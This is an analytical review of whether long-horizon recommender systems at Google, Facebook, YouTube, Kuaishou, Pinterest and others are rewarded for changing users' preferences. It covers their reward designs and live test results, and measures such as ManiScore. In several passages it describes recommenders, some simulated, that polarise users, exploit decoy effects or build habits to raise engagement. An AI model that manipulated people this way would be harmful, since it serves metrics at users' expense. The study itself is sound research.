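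Google deliberately gave its ad system this incentive. In experiments that typically ran for about three months each, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been shown. The team built a model to predict this level from short-term measurements and used it to define a long-term objective for judging new versions of the system. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to put more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

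A change in how people respond to the same advertisements counts as a preference shift under the definition used here, so Google was selecting versions of its system partly for the changes they caused in users. The changes were welcome, and a longer horizon led to fewer ads. But the lasting effect in search advertising is mostly on users' trust in a type of content, so this case is weak evidence about whether a feed would gain by altering its users' politics or hobbies.

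Simionato and colleagues, at Huawei, tried to get the same information from shorter tests. Users usually enter an experiment on different days, so someone who has had the new version for five days can be compared with a newcomer on many dates. Google's method uses one such comparison for each length of exposure. The Huawei method averages all of them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations its confidence intervals were half as wide as those of Google's method. The test was fairly easy, however, because the team added an artificial effect that faded exponentially to 14 days of real click data from 41,768 users, and then fitted an exponential curve to recover it.

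Their other point bears more directly on what an outer loop selects for. They simulated a streaming service that inserts an advertisement between streams. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the long-term effect was only 0.02, so the change looked harmless. But the advertisement also drove people away, and the total value of the users, counting those who had left as zero, fell by 0.70. A company that scores rankers per active user rewards a version for losing the people it serves badly. This is the covariate shift that Krueger's team described, and counting departed users in the score removes the reward.

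Measured user learning may reflect what the ranker has learned about users rather than a change in the users themselves. On a personalised feed, people who have used one version for weeks have also given the ranker weeks of data about themselves. In the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues, each user in the boosted group received at most one boosted video, and only about 18% saw any reminder. The groups still differed for weeks afterwards, which the team attributed to what the recommender had learned. Google's method of redrawing groups daily would count that difference as user learning.

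Ordinary A/B tests also miss effects that reach both the treatment and control groups. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, report that A/B tests of exploration on a large short-video platform often show no gain or a loss in engagement. Much of the benefit comes through the stock of videos, which both groups share, so a new video that finds its audience in one group becomes available to the other. Some platforms keep a *holdout group*, users who receive none of the changes under test, to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes one at Facebook. Such a group could also be a baseline for measuring how much a feed had changed other users' tastes.

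Pinterest's and Kuaishou's papers report no measurement of whether the rankers changed users' preferences. The winning versions got slightly more engagement and retention, but a better match to existing tastes would explain that, so the papers are not evidence that choosing rankers by long experiments favoured those that shift preferences.

### How much a test can select

Even a long experiment can pass only a limited amount of information into a ranker. Picking the best of 1,000 versions provides at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and less when results are noisy. Ten bits are enough to set ten on-off switches, or to fix one weight to about one part in a thousand. Doubling the number of versions adds one bit.

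Population-based training selects far more often. Each time it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, it doubles the best fifth's share of the population, which provides about 0.4 bits of selection. A hundred rounds can provide up to 40 bits. Selection from a platform's tests can also add up. Collis says that companies such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day, but each test usually covers a separate question about a large product.

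Choosing among 1,000 versions of a ranker is very unlikely to produce a strategy as elaborate as the profiling and polarising in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. If a strategy like that appeared by accident in one version in a million, a pool of 1,000 would almost certainly not contain it. The pool could easily contain a version with a simpler property, such as a high weight on angry replies that gradually makes people angrier and brings them back more often. Tests lasting weeks would then favour that version, even if nobody was looking for this effect.

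Automation is increasing the number of ranker versions. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents built on large language models that propose changes to YouTube's ranking model. The system quickly screens the proposals on past data, then runs slower tests on live users to see how those that pass affect the company's main business measures. On average, the resulting launches did better than 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide measure. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other projects in which language models write and test changes to a recommender.

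The screening limits how much YouTube's system can select for changes in users, because only the live stage can detect such changes. If ten of 1,000 proposals reach that stage, choosing one of them applies about 3.3 bits of selection, however many proposals the agents wrote. But the ranker that YouTube's agents modify is trained with reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning, so it may have a longer horizon before any experiment begins.

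## The first reinforcement learning recommenders at Facebook and YouTube

By the end of 2018, Facebook and YouTube were both using reinforcement learning (RL) recommenders on real users. Each company wanted its system to learn from what people did after their first response to a recommendation, and such training can in principle reward a system for changing its users. The strength of that incentive depended on engineering choices, such as how many hours of later viewing counted toward the reward and which other models affected what appeared on the screen.

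### Notifications at Facebook

Facebook sends people phone notifications about comments on their posts, updates from friends and other activity. It used to filter these with supervised models that predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification or have a meaningful interaction because of it. Facebook used a weighted sum of the predictions to decide what to send, much as X uses a formula to rank posts. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) says this score missed effects that appear long after the decision or can't be traced to one notification. Horizon is the open-source platform that Facebook built to train RL systems on its logs.

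The new system used deep Q-learning. For each candidate notification, a neural network estimates the total discounted reward that would follow from sending it, $Q(\text{send})$, and from dropping it, $Q(\text{drop})$. The reward counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Facebook sends the notification if

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(Q(\text{send}) - Q(\text{drop})\big) \geq \text{threshold},$$

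where the sigmoid function squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. A controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's share, so any extra activity probably didn't come from sending more.

Facebook retrained the model every day on data from the people it served. In an A/B test, the model initially matched the supervised system, then outperformed it over the following days. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figures. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data. It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering the quality of the notifications.

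The commenter who raised this system in the 2021 forum discussion found it worrying, but noted that the published account does not show whether a short-horizon bandit could have done the same job. Unlike the old system, the new one counted later rewards and compared sending a notification with not sending one. The comparison alone can raise activity. Suppose Anna clicks on 40% of her notifications but opens Facebook on 94% of days without one and 95% of days with one. Ben clicks on 10% of his, but a notification raises his chance of opening Facebook from 20% to 30%. A click predictor would send the notification to Anna. A bandit with a discount factor of 0 and a reward for the day's activity would send it to Ben without planning ahead.

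Horizon includes a tool that could help to settle the question. Before any RL training, it models how the recorded features of a person's situation respond to the system's actions and how well they predict reward. If no feature both responds to the actions and predicts reward, engineers can treat the problem as a bandit problem. The tool in effect checks the data for the path that Everitt and colleagues look for in their diagrams, from a decision through the user to the reward. Gauci and colleagues say that it caught many badly specified problems, but they don't say what it found for notifications. Finding such a path would not prove that notifications change people's tastes, because the number of notifications someone received this week also responds to the system's actions, and it may predict reward simply because people get tired of them.

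### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

YouTube picks videos in two stages. Many candidate generators each select a small set from a catalogue of millions, and a separate ranking model then scores these videos for the home page and the panel beside a playing video. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the generators, which learns with REINFORCE, the same general method that Krueger's team used for the game against one's past self.

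The generator represents each user by a *state*, a list of numbers that a neural network updates as the user watches videos. Given the state, the policy assigns every video a probability. Training raises the probability of a video the user watched at step $t$ in proportion to $R_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards for that video and those shown after it. A video the user doesn't click gets a reward of zero. The sum covers 4 to 10 hours, so a video that starts an evening of viewing gets credit for part of that viewing.

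Basic REINFORCE learns from the results of its own current policy. The recommenders in the earlier simulations could do this because a simulator supplied as many trials as they needed, an advantage Rawat (2026) calls "simulator omnipotence" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Chen and colleagues considered a realistic simulation of YouTube unworkable. Instead, they had logs that arrived every few hours and recorded the choices of older versions of their recommender and of other recommenders.

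They show what goes wrong with a small example. There are ten items, and item $i$ always brings a reward of $i$. The old system favours the worst items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10, and earns an average reward of 4. If REINFORCE treats this log as its own experience, each item ends up with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. Working this out gives an average reward of only 5.5, and the best item appears 4.5% of the time, no more often than the worst. To correct for this, the team multiplies each log entry by

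$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

the probability of the choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the mixture of old ones. With this weight, the policy learns to show item 10 every time. Many of the other recommenders were outside the team's control, so a second part of the network estimates $\beta$ from the log.

A full correction would also multiply by a ratio for every later choice in the sequence, but such products vary enormously. If the new policy were twice as likely as the old ones to make each of ten choices, the weight would be 1,024. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the ratio for the current choice and accepted a small bias.

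The shortcut also limits how far ahead the generator can plan, because the later rewards in $R_t$ depend on what the older systems showed next, as they do with a delayed label. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this work and corrects for several steps.

The other correction deals with the fact that YouTube shows many videos together. The standard method finds the best single item. In a simulation with one item worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, it put nearly all of its probability on the first, although the system had room for two. Chen and colleagues instead trained on the probability that a video appears at least once in $K$ draws, which is $1 - (1-\pi)^K$. This multiplies each update by

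$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}.$$

With $K = 16$, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1%, about 3.3 at 10% and less than 0.001 at 50%. Training raises a promising video's probability until the video is nearly certain to appear on the page, then leaves the remaining probability to other videos.

### Live gains from a fixed horizon

YouTube tested the changes one after another on live traffic:

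| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding exploratory data to training | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correcting for older policies | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-$K$ correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The correction for older policies also nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the videos the existing model nominated most. YouTube compared each change with the version before it and trained on data from whichever system was running at the time, so the three gains can't simply be added.

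Chen and colleagues used the same reward function for the old and new model in every experiment. That reward already counted viewing in the hours after a recommendation, so the results measure how much YouTube gained from correcting for bias in its logs and from choosing a better full page of recommendations, but not how much it gained from the longer horizon. To measure that, the team would have had to run the same generator with a reward for the immediate response alone, and the paper reports no such test.

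### SlateQ

A different Google team did run such a comparison on the ranking stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes YouTube's ranker at the time as myopic. It scored videos by their expected immediate engagement, along with several other predictions. The team replaced the immediate-engagement prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement and left the other predictions, the inputs and the network structure unchanged.

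The obstacle was the number of possible slates. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten videos from 1,000 candidates, far too many for a learner to estimate the long-term value of each. Ie and colleagues showed that they could calculate it from the values of single videos:

$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\,\bar{Q}(s, i)$$

Here $P(i \mid s, A)$ is the probability that the user picks video $i$ from slate $A$, and $\bar{Q}(s, i)$ is the long-term value if they pick it. This works if people pick at most one video from each slate and the videos they pass over have no effect on what they do later. The training target for a watched video is the immediate engagement plus the discounted value of the slate on the user's next visit to the home page.

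YouTube gave the new ranker to a small fraction of its users for three weeks. Their sessions had consistently more engagement time than those of users on the ordinary ranker, and the difference was statistically significant. Ie and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a graph. The two rankers differed in little besides the horizon, so this test is better evidence than the REINFORCE tests were that a longer horizon raises engagement on a real platform.

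The result doesn't show how the ranker achieved it. The ranker could have changed what people liked, chosen videos that lead on to others, or chosen better videos. In the team's simulation, the long-horizon systems recommended documents of much higher quality, which lengthened users' sessions. They scored an average of between 168.4 and 174.6 per session, compared with 166.3 for the short-horizon system and 159.2 for random recommendations.

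The live ranker made only one step of improvement. It learned the long-term value of videos under the policy then in use and picked the videos with the highest values. Full Q-learning would also account for how its own later choices would differ from that policy's. In the simulation, the single step achieved about three-quarters of the gain over the short-horizon system that full Q-learning did, when full Q-learning had the most careful training and built slates the same way. Repeating the step with each retraining would let planning build up, but a three-week test leaves little time for that.

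### "Toward a different state"

In February 2019 Minmin Chen, the first author of the REINFORCE paper, gave a talk about the system at an AI conference. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, came across a recording with fewer than a thousand views and asked experts to explain its technical language, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm*.

*The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019) follows Caleb Cain, a college dropout who was drawn into far-right politics through YouTube and later left them. The article calls YouTube's new recommendation system, Reinforce, a kind of "long-term addiction machine" that keeps people watching by expanding their tastes. It quotes Chen as saying that YouTube can "lead the users toward a different state, versus recommending content that is familiar". She said Reinforce was YouTube's most successful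 launch in two years and had raised views across the site by nearly 1%.

A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used RL in its recommendations but disputed that the launch was its most successful in two years. He said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias towards popular videos. Other officials denied that the algorithm steered people towards extreme content, citing internal tests that they declined to share. The remark still spread, and Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, took it as the company boasting that it could incite a "different state" in its viewers.

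The sentence sounds much less strange to an RL researcher. REINFORCE is the name of a general learning algorithm, and "state" is a standard RL term. In YouTube's system, the state is a summary of the user's history, which changes every time they watch something, even if their tastes stay the same. Any RL system with a horizon longer than one step learns which states bring more reward and tends to move towards them.

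The technical reading doesn't fully explain the remark, however. Chen and colleagues designed the state to capture users' evolving interests, and in the talk she contrasted the new state with familiar content, so she probably meant introducing people to new subjects, which can be a preference shift in the broad sense. But her remark describes what the designers hoped the system would do. The published experiments measured viewing, and none tested whether users' tastes had changed.

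YouTube's explanation fits the experiments fairly well, since the correction for older policies moved nominations away from already popular videos. It is also compatible with Chen's account, because the REINFORCE system both offset popularity bias and was rewarded for several hours of later viewing.

REINFORCE is unlikely to have caused Cain's radicalisation. The article describes his transformation as complete by election night in November 2016, and REINFORCE presumably launched after February 2017, since Chen called it the most successful launch in two years when speaking in February 2019. If the system influenced him at all, it did so closer to 2018, when YouTube started to recommend the left-wing videos that changed his mind again. Before then, the recommender that the article describes gave extra weight to watch time and tended to show people videos like the ones they had already watched,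 which an ordinary short-horizon ranker could have done.

### How far these systems planned

Several features of the REINFORCE generator shortened its horizon in practice. It got credit for changing a user's taste only if the change led to extra viewing within ten hours at most. It also learned only from videos that earned some reward, and its designers assumed that videos a user ignored had no effect on the user's state. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation polarised people mainly by showing them articles they didn't click on. YouTube's generator could not have learned that tactic in the same way, because it would have received credit only on the few occasions when somebody clicked.

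The ranking stage further limited the generator's influence. If the generator nominated genre B because of the taste it would create, a ranker that scored immediate engagement would still have put A first. A long-horizon generator can influence which videos a short-horizon ranker scores, but it can't make the ranker put a less immediately engaging video first. SlateQ removed this limit by changing the ranker, though Ie and colleagues report an experiment, not a permanent launch.

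The SlateQ paper doesn't give enough detail to determine how far ahead the system looked. SlateQ gives a reward at time $t_2$ a weight of $\gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$ relative to one at $t_1$ and ignores everything after $N$ days, but the paper doesn't specify $N$, $c$ or the value of $\gamma$ used in the live system. With $\gamma = 0.9$, viewing a week later would count for about 48% as much as viewing now if $c$ were one day, and about 0.000002% as much if $c$ were one hour.

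A system with a discount factor above 0 can therefore still behave as if it had no horizon. Pantea's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example. Pantea trained SlateQ and a version of Q-learning that treats each slate as a single action, using simulated users whose interests shift as they consume items. Each user has 500 units of time, and the average item lasts five. Good items give back a little of the time spent on them, so a system that planned ahead would favour quality to lengthen sessions.

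With $\gamma = 0.5$, the average quality of both systems' recommendations was between 0.66 and 0.68, hardly above the 0.64 to 0.66 for random ones. SlateQ still earned 9–14% more engagement than random recommendations, mostly by matching items to what users already liked. Pantea concluded that both systems were generally myopic.

This is because at $\gamma = 0.5$ a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of a reward now, and the extra time that a good item brings comes at the end of a session of about a hundred items or more. The thesis reports no other discount factor, so it can't show at what value planning would begin. There was also little to gain from planning, since by the thesis's formula an item of average quality gives back about 7% of the time spent on it and a perfect one about 11%. Even so, the result is a useful contrast with the recommenders that learned to shift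 simulated users, which had discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999.

Little is public about how YouTube ranks videos today. A 2019 description of its ranker as short-horizon is probably out of date, because 2026 work on language-model agents that propose changes to the ranker describes it as trained with RL. YouTube doesn't appear to have published that model's discount factor, the period over which it counts rewards, or a comparison with a short-horizon version, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would get any credit for a taste that took months to form. Kuaishou and other platforms have published more about their later systems, some of which reward the recommender directly when users come back.

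## Reinforcement learning for user retention at Kuaishou and other platforms

Kuaishou ranks short videos by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much as X ranks posts. X uses the same weights for every user, but at Kuaishou an RL system picks new weights for each request, and its reward depends on how soon the user opens the app again. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as one of the first to optimise retention directly in a short-video app.

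### How return time becomes a reward

A session starts when someone opens the app and ends when they leave it. Each time the app requests more videos, the system observes a state that includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on their past behaviour, the videos from their last three requests and how they reacted to them, and features of the candidate videos. The action is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each of these predictions: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a share, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. Kuaishou adds up the weighted predictions for each candidate and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

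The return time $T_i$ is the gap between the last request of session $i$ and the first request of the next session. The system tries to minimise

$$T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \dots$$

Kuaishou set $\gamma$ to 0.95, which worked better than the other values it tried. It discounts only between sessions, because discounting at every request would have given returns in later sessions almost no weight. At 0.95, the weights on all future sessions add up to 20, which is about a week of sessions for someone who opens the app three times a day.

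If a feed makes someone fond of a genre and they come back sooner as a result, the recommendations that created the fondness get credit for each quicker return. Training can therefore reward this system for changing users' interests. Its influence is crude, though, because it controls only how much each predicted reaction counts and can't choose a genre. For instance, it could raise the weight on follows if people who follow more creators have more reason to come back.

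People also return for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as weekends or big news events. To reduce this noise, the team divides each return time by a prediction. A separate model estimates the probability $p$ that the user will return sooner than $T_{60}$, the time within which 60% of returns happen, and the reward signal becomes

$$\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_{60}},$$

with an upper limit of 3. Lower values are better. Suppose $T_{60}$ is 10 hours, a frequent user has $p = 0.8$ and an occasional user has $p = 0.2$. The predicted times are 2 hours and 8 hours. If both return after 4 hours, the signal is 2 for the frequent user, which is bad, and 0.5 for the occasional one, which is good.

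This division may weaken the incentive to change habits permanently. If the feed turns the occasional user into someone who returns every 2 hours, the signal falls to 0.25 at first. Once the predictor adjusts to the new habit, the predicted time is also 2 hours and the signal goes back to 1. Training would then reward the system for forming the habit but not for maintaining it. Cai and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which depends on predictor inputs they don't list. They also don't explain how training counts people who never come back and so have no return time.

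The return signal arrives hours or days late, and only once per session, so the team added an immediate reward equal to the watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, along with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A second network estimates the future total of these rewards, and the policy gives this estimate the same weight as the return estimate. Much of what the system optimizes is therefore ordinary engagement over a long horizon. To keep training stable when rewards come from an older policy, the team gives less weight to logged examples that differ more from what the current policy would do. It also trains separate policies for highly active and less active users, so that the active ones don't dominate the learning.

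### Simulated and live results

The team first tested the system on simulated users built from KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou logs. The simulator predicts how a user reacts, when they leave, and on which of the next ten days they return.

| Method | Average days until return | Share returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, a common way to search for ranking weights | 2.036 | 0.587 |
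| TD3, a general-purpose RL algorithm | 2.009 | 0.592 |
| Return time only, $\gamma = 0$ | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| Return time only, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full system | 1.892 | 0.618 |

Even the version with $\gamma = 0$ has a longer horizon than a next-item ranker, because its objective still includes the next return. Extending the horizon to later sessions brought people back 0.040 days (about an hour) sooner, which is just over a quarter of the full system's improvement over the cross-entropy method. Nearly half of that improvement came from the techniques for noise, bias and delay.

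Kuaishou then randomly assigned real users to either the RL system or the cross-entropy method. After about 100 days, the RL group opened the app 0.45% more often. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. Someone who opens the app five times a day would open it one extra time about every 44 days. Cai and colleagues consider a retention gain of 0.01% statistically significant at this scale. Kuaishou launched the system across the whole app. *SaFRO* (2026), a later RL system for Kuaishou's video search, uses it as a baseline.

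The gap between the two groups grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that training was working. Users gradually forming a habit would produce a similar curve, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A group redrawn daily, like Google's, could have done so because its users see the new system without the long exposure. Cai and colleagues also don't say what outcome the cross-entropy method was optimizing, so the live test doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

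### Rewarding attachment to a creator

A second Kuaishou system is designed to strengthen the tie between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair as a separate learning problem. The state covers the viewer, the creator and their shared history, such as total watch time and the number of gifts. The action raises or lowers the ranking score of that creator's video. The system receives a reward of 1 for a click, a substantial view, a follow or a virtual gift, and estimates the long-run total reward for each type of interaction separately.

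In this system, the next step is the next time the viewer interacts with the same creator, which might be weeks away. The discount factor therefore applies per interaction, regardless of the time between them. A value of 0.9 did best in simulation, which gives a horizon of about ten interactions with one creator. Kuaishou can't store the full history of every viewer-creator pair, and it could link consecutive interactions only 47% of the time. It trained a model to predict each pair's next state, so its long-horizon estimates depend partly on predicted states.

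Of the live systems in this section, this one has the most direct incentive to change what users want. Li and colleagues describe the intended progression as click, then follow, then gift. A viewer who pays a creator they would have scrolled past a month earlier has undergone a preference shift in the broad sense, because they respond differently to the same videos.

Kuaishou tested the system from July to October 2024 on the live-stream feed of Kwai, its international app, with 20% of users in the treatment group. Revenue rose by 38.64%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13.43% to 60.31%. The number of pairs with a deep relationship rose by 5.85% (interval 1.34% to 8.93%), and creators gained 8.28% more new followers (0.91% to 14.38%). In November and December, Kuaishou tested a version on its short-video feed that optimized long-run watch time instead. Watch time rose by 0.131%,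 daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

The simulated gains were far larger. Watch time per session was 377 for the new system and 59 for an ordinary ranker, though users clicked a smaller share of videos with the new system (50%, against 59%). The live control group probably had a much stronger recommender than the simulated ranker, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the gap between a sixfold gain in simulation and a live gain of about an eighth of a percent is a reason to be careful with claims about long horizons that come only from simulated users.

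### Horizons that end with the session

Most platforms avoid training directly on return visits. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest explain that these signals are sparse and arrive late, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for a return. Netflix's paper *GenRec* (2026) reports that the company uses estimates of long-term satisfaction to weight the examples in its ranker's ordinary training, and that it preferred this to full RL because it is simpler, cheaper and more stable.

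Pinterest used RL for a video feed, but counted rewards only until the user left. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used an existing model as a simulated user. The model predicts a user's immediate reactions to a video, including whether they will save it or leave. An RL agent picks a video, the model predicts the reactions, and the simulator adds the video and the reactions to the user's recent history before the agent picks again. The agent's reward at each step is the predicted probability of a save. The discount factor is 0.75, which gives an effective horizon of about four videos.

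That is still long enough to favour changing the two-genre user's taste in any session of at least four videos, but not if their taste grew a tenth as fast.

In a test on 40 million users, Pinterest compared the RL agent with a greedy policy that showed the video with the highest predicted chance of an immediate save. The RL group watched 8.85% more videos, watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds, saved 3.69% more and had 4.71% more sessions with at least ten interactions. The two policies used similar networks and the same kind of reward, so this is one of the better live tests of the effect of a longer horizon. But the greedy baseline ranked by saves alone, whereas platforms usually combine many predictions, so the gain over a full production ranker might be smaller. Watching probably rose more than saving because a user who stays longer gives the agent more chances of a save.

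The simulator may also count tastes that users already had as effects of the agent, because ordinary logs don't separate old tastes from new ones. A model trained on these logs would predict more interest in cooking after any cooking video. Ben Ayed and colleagues leave horizons across several sessions for future work.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, from researchers at the Russian company VK, applies a similar horizon to music. The reward for each recommended track is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the user played, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The team trained the system on logs from a public dataset of five billion interactions. They compared it with a model that predicts the next track and another trained only on tracks that people liked or played to the end. All three had the same data and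 computing time.

The researchers estimated the reward each system would earn per session by combining logged outcomes with a model of user feedback. The RL system scored 0.631, the model trained on positive reactions 0.618 and the next-track model 0.605. When they relied on the feedback model alone, the RL system's lead over the model trained on positive reactions shrank to 0.2%. These results are offline, so they don't show that real listeners would respond the same way.

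In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers drew several possible sequences of eight tracks before each recommendation, used the feedback model to predict the reactions, and played the first track of the best sequence. With enough sequences, the model trained only on immediate positive reactions matched or slightly outperformed the RL system, as estimated by the feedback model. The same feedback model chose and graded the sequences, so the gain may not carry over to real users. Still, the method gives a short-horizon model a horizon of eight tracks after training, so inspecting only the training objective is not enough to judge whether a system is short-sighted.

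### Generative recommenders

Some recent recommenders generate the next items directly, as a language model generates words, instead of scoring a list of candidates. Engineers often fine-tune these systems with RL, but this doesn't necessarily lengthen their horizon. In Kuaishou's OneRec, for example, a reward model scores the generated items. The VK researchers argue that this kind of RL aligns the system with the reward model but doesn't optimise long-term reward.

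*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describe two versions of the system, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a variant for Kwai in Brazil. *GenRec* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD that is unrelated to Netflix's system of the same name.

| Source | Comparison | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | OneRec, with a reward model choosing among its outputs, against the old system; one week, 5% of traffic | Time in app +0.54% on Kuaishou and +1.24% on Kuaishou Lite; seven-day retention measure +0.05% and +0.08% |
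| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Second version against the first | Time in app +0.467% and +0.741%; seven-day retention measure +0.069% and +0.034% |
| *GenRec* (JD) | With and without RL tuning; one month, 10% of traffic each | Clicks +9.5% with RL and +8.5% without; transactions +8.7% and +7.3% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Three extra decoders, for watch time, sharing and new videos, against one; seven days | Time per device +0.37%; users retained on day 7 +0.19% |

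At JD, RL tuning accounts for only about one percentage point of the rise in clicks. The result from Brazil is more useful for interpreting retention gains. The engineers changed how the system finds candidate videos but kept the same ranking stages, and none of the three new decoders targets return visits. Day-7 retention still rose about three times as much as in Kuaishou's test of its retention system. The apps and baselines differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better, but the Brazil result does show that retention can rise without a longer horizon.

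The reward also affects which kind of use increases. In tests of OneRec's second version, RL with a reward model increased interactions such as likes more than RL on real user feedback did, but increased time in the app less. A higher reward doesn't guarantee more use. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one RL variant improved some of its offline reward scores but produced no significant change in engagement in a live test.

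### Measuring understanding and manipulation

A recommender can raise engagement by understanding people better or by exploiting their weaknesses, and a click count doesn't reveal which. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a simulation framework called Mirror to tell the two apart. Before any recommendations, each simulated user scores every item on its own. The highest-scoring items are the user's initial favourites. The researchers then run a recommender and record two things, the click rate $C$ and the share $F$ of clicks that go to initial favourites. They compare these with the values $C_U$ and $F_U$ for the same items ranked by initial preference:

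$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U - F}{F_U + F},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C - C_U}{C + C_U},\, 0\right\}\right)$$

A score of 1 means no manipulation by this measure. The score rises when fewer clicks go to favourites and when the list gets more clicks overall.

One of the paper's experiments uses the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar one look better. A traveller chooses between a slow, cheap journey (time 0.8, price 0.2) and a fast, expensive one (time 0.1, price 0.8), and slightly prefers the fast one. Under the paper's formula, they pick the fast journey 39% of the time and the slow one 35%. Adding a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the slow journey (time 1.0, price 0.4) cuts the fast journey's share to 24%, while the slow one keeps 33%. The chance that the traveller picks any journey rises from 74% to 76%. A ranker that placed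 the decoy near the top would therefore get more clicks but serve the traveller worse, even though their underlying preferences never changed.

For recommendations over time, Zhu and colleagues also measure *preference shift*, which compares a user's ranked favourites before and after. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for completely different ones. In one experiment, users have 20 rounds and a limited time budget, and better items use up less of it. One strategy plans ahead by estimating future clicks, and another always recommends items that match users' initial tastes. They trained two click predictors on an equal mixture of logs from both strategies.

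| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves initial tastes | 0.363 | 0.669 | 0.002 |
| Click predictor without click history | 0.373 | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| Click predictor with click history | 0.383 | 0.320 | 0.014 |
| Planner | 0.386 | 0.280 | 0.020 |

Both predictors were trained only on immediate clicks, but the one that saw users' recent clicks behaved much like the planner. A short-horizon ranker trained on a long-horizon system's logs can therefore have similar effects on users. Platforms that run both kinds of system could miss this, because the short-horizon ranker's training objective would look harmless.

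The measures distinguish gains made by serving people's initial tastes from all other gains, which can come from discovery, welcome change or exploitation. They therefore separate understanding from exploitation less cleanly than the title suggests. Zhu and colleagues count any preference change that increases the platform's revenue as manipulation. In the experiment above, however, the planner tends to move people towards better items, which many users would welcome. Someone who discovers a new interest also clicks on fewer initial favourites. ManiScore can even exceed 1 when clicks rise and the share going to favourites stays the same.

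In an experiment with users modelled on data from NetEase's games, preference shift was 0.65 under the strategy that served initial tastes and 0.77 under an RL strategy that maximised clicks. Click predictors that took recent behaviour into account reached about 0.77, compared with 0.76 for those that didn't. Most of the measured shift therefore came from recommending anything at all. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated, but the experiment involved only a model of real users.

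### What the live gains consist of

Better ordering explains at least some of the gains, because the order of videos can lengthen a session without any learning. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a small study with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. Users who saw recommendations from the same category as the video they were watching had longer sessions and more watch time than users who saw an even mix of categories. An RL system that discovered this rule would get credit for planning, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

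Part of the rise in new followers on Kwai could have come from the system introducing viewers to creators they would have liked anyway. The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues showed how this kind of discovery can look like a lasting change in taste.

Habit could plausibly explain Kuaishou's retention results, because the reward depends on how soon people reopen the app. Someone could start opening it more often out of boredom while still liking the same videos. That would matter to the user, but it would not be a preference shift under the definition used here.

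None of the live results rules out changed preferences, even though the effects are small. An average rise of 0.45% in app openings could mean that everyone opens the app slightly more, or that 1% of users open it 45% more and the rest don't change. An average over millions of people would not reveal the second case, which is more worrying if the affected users are unusually easy to influence.

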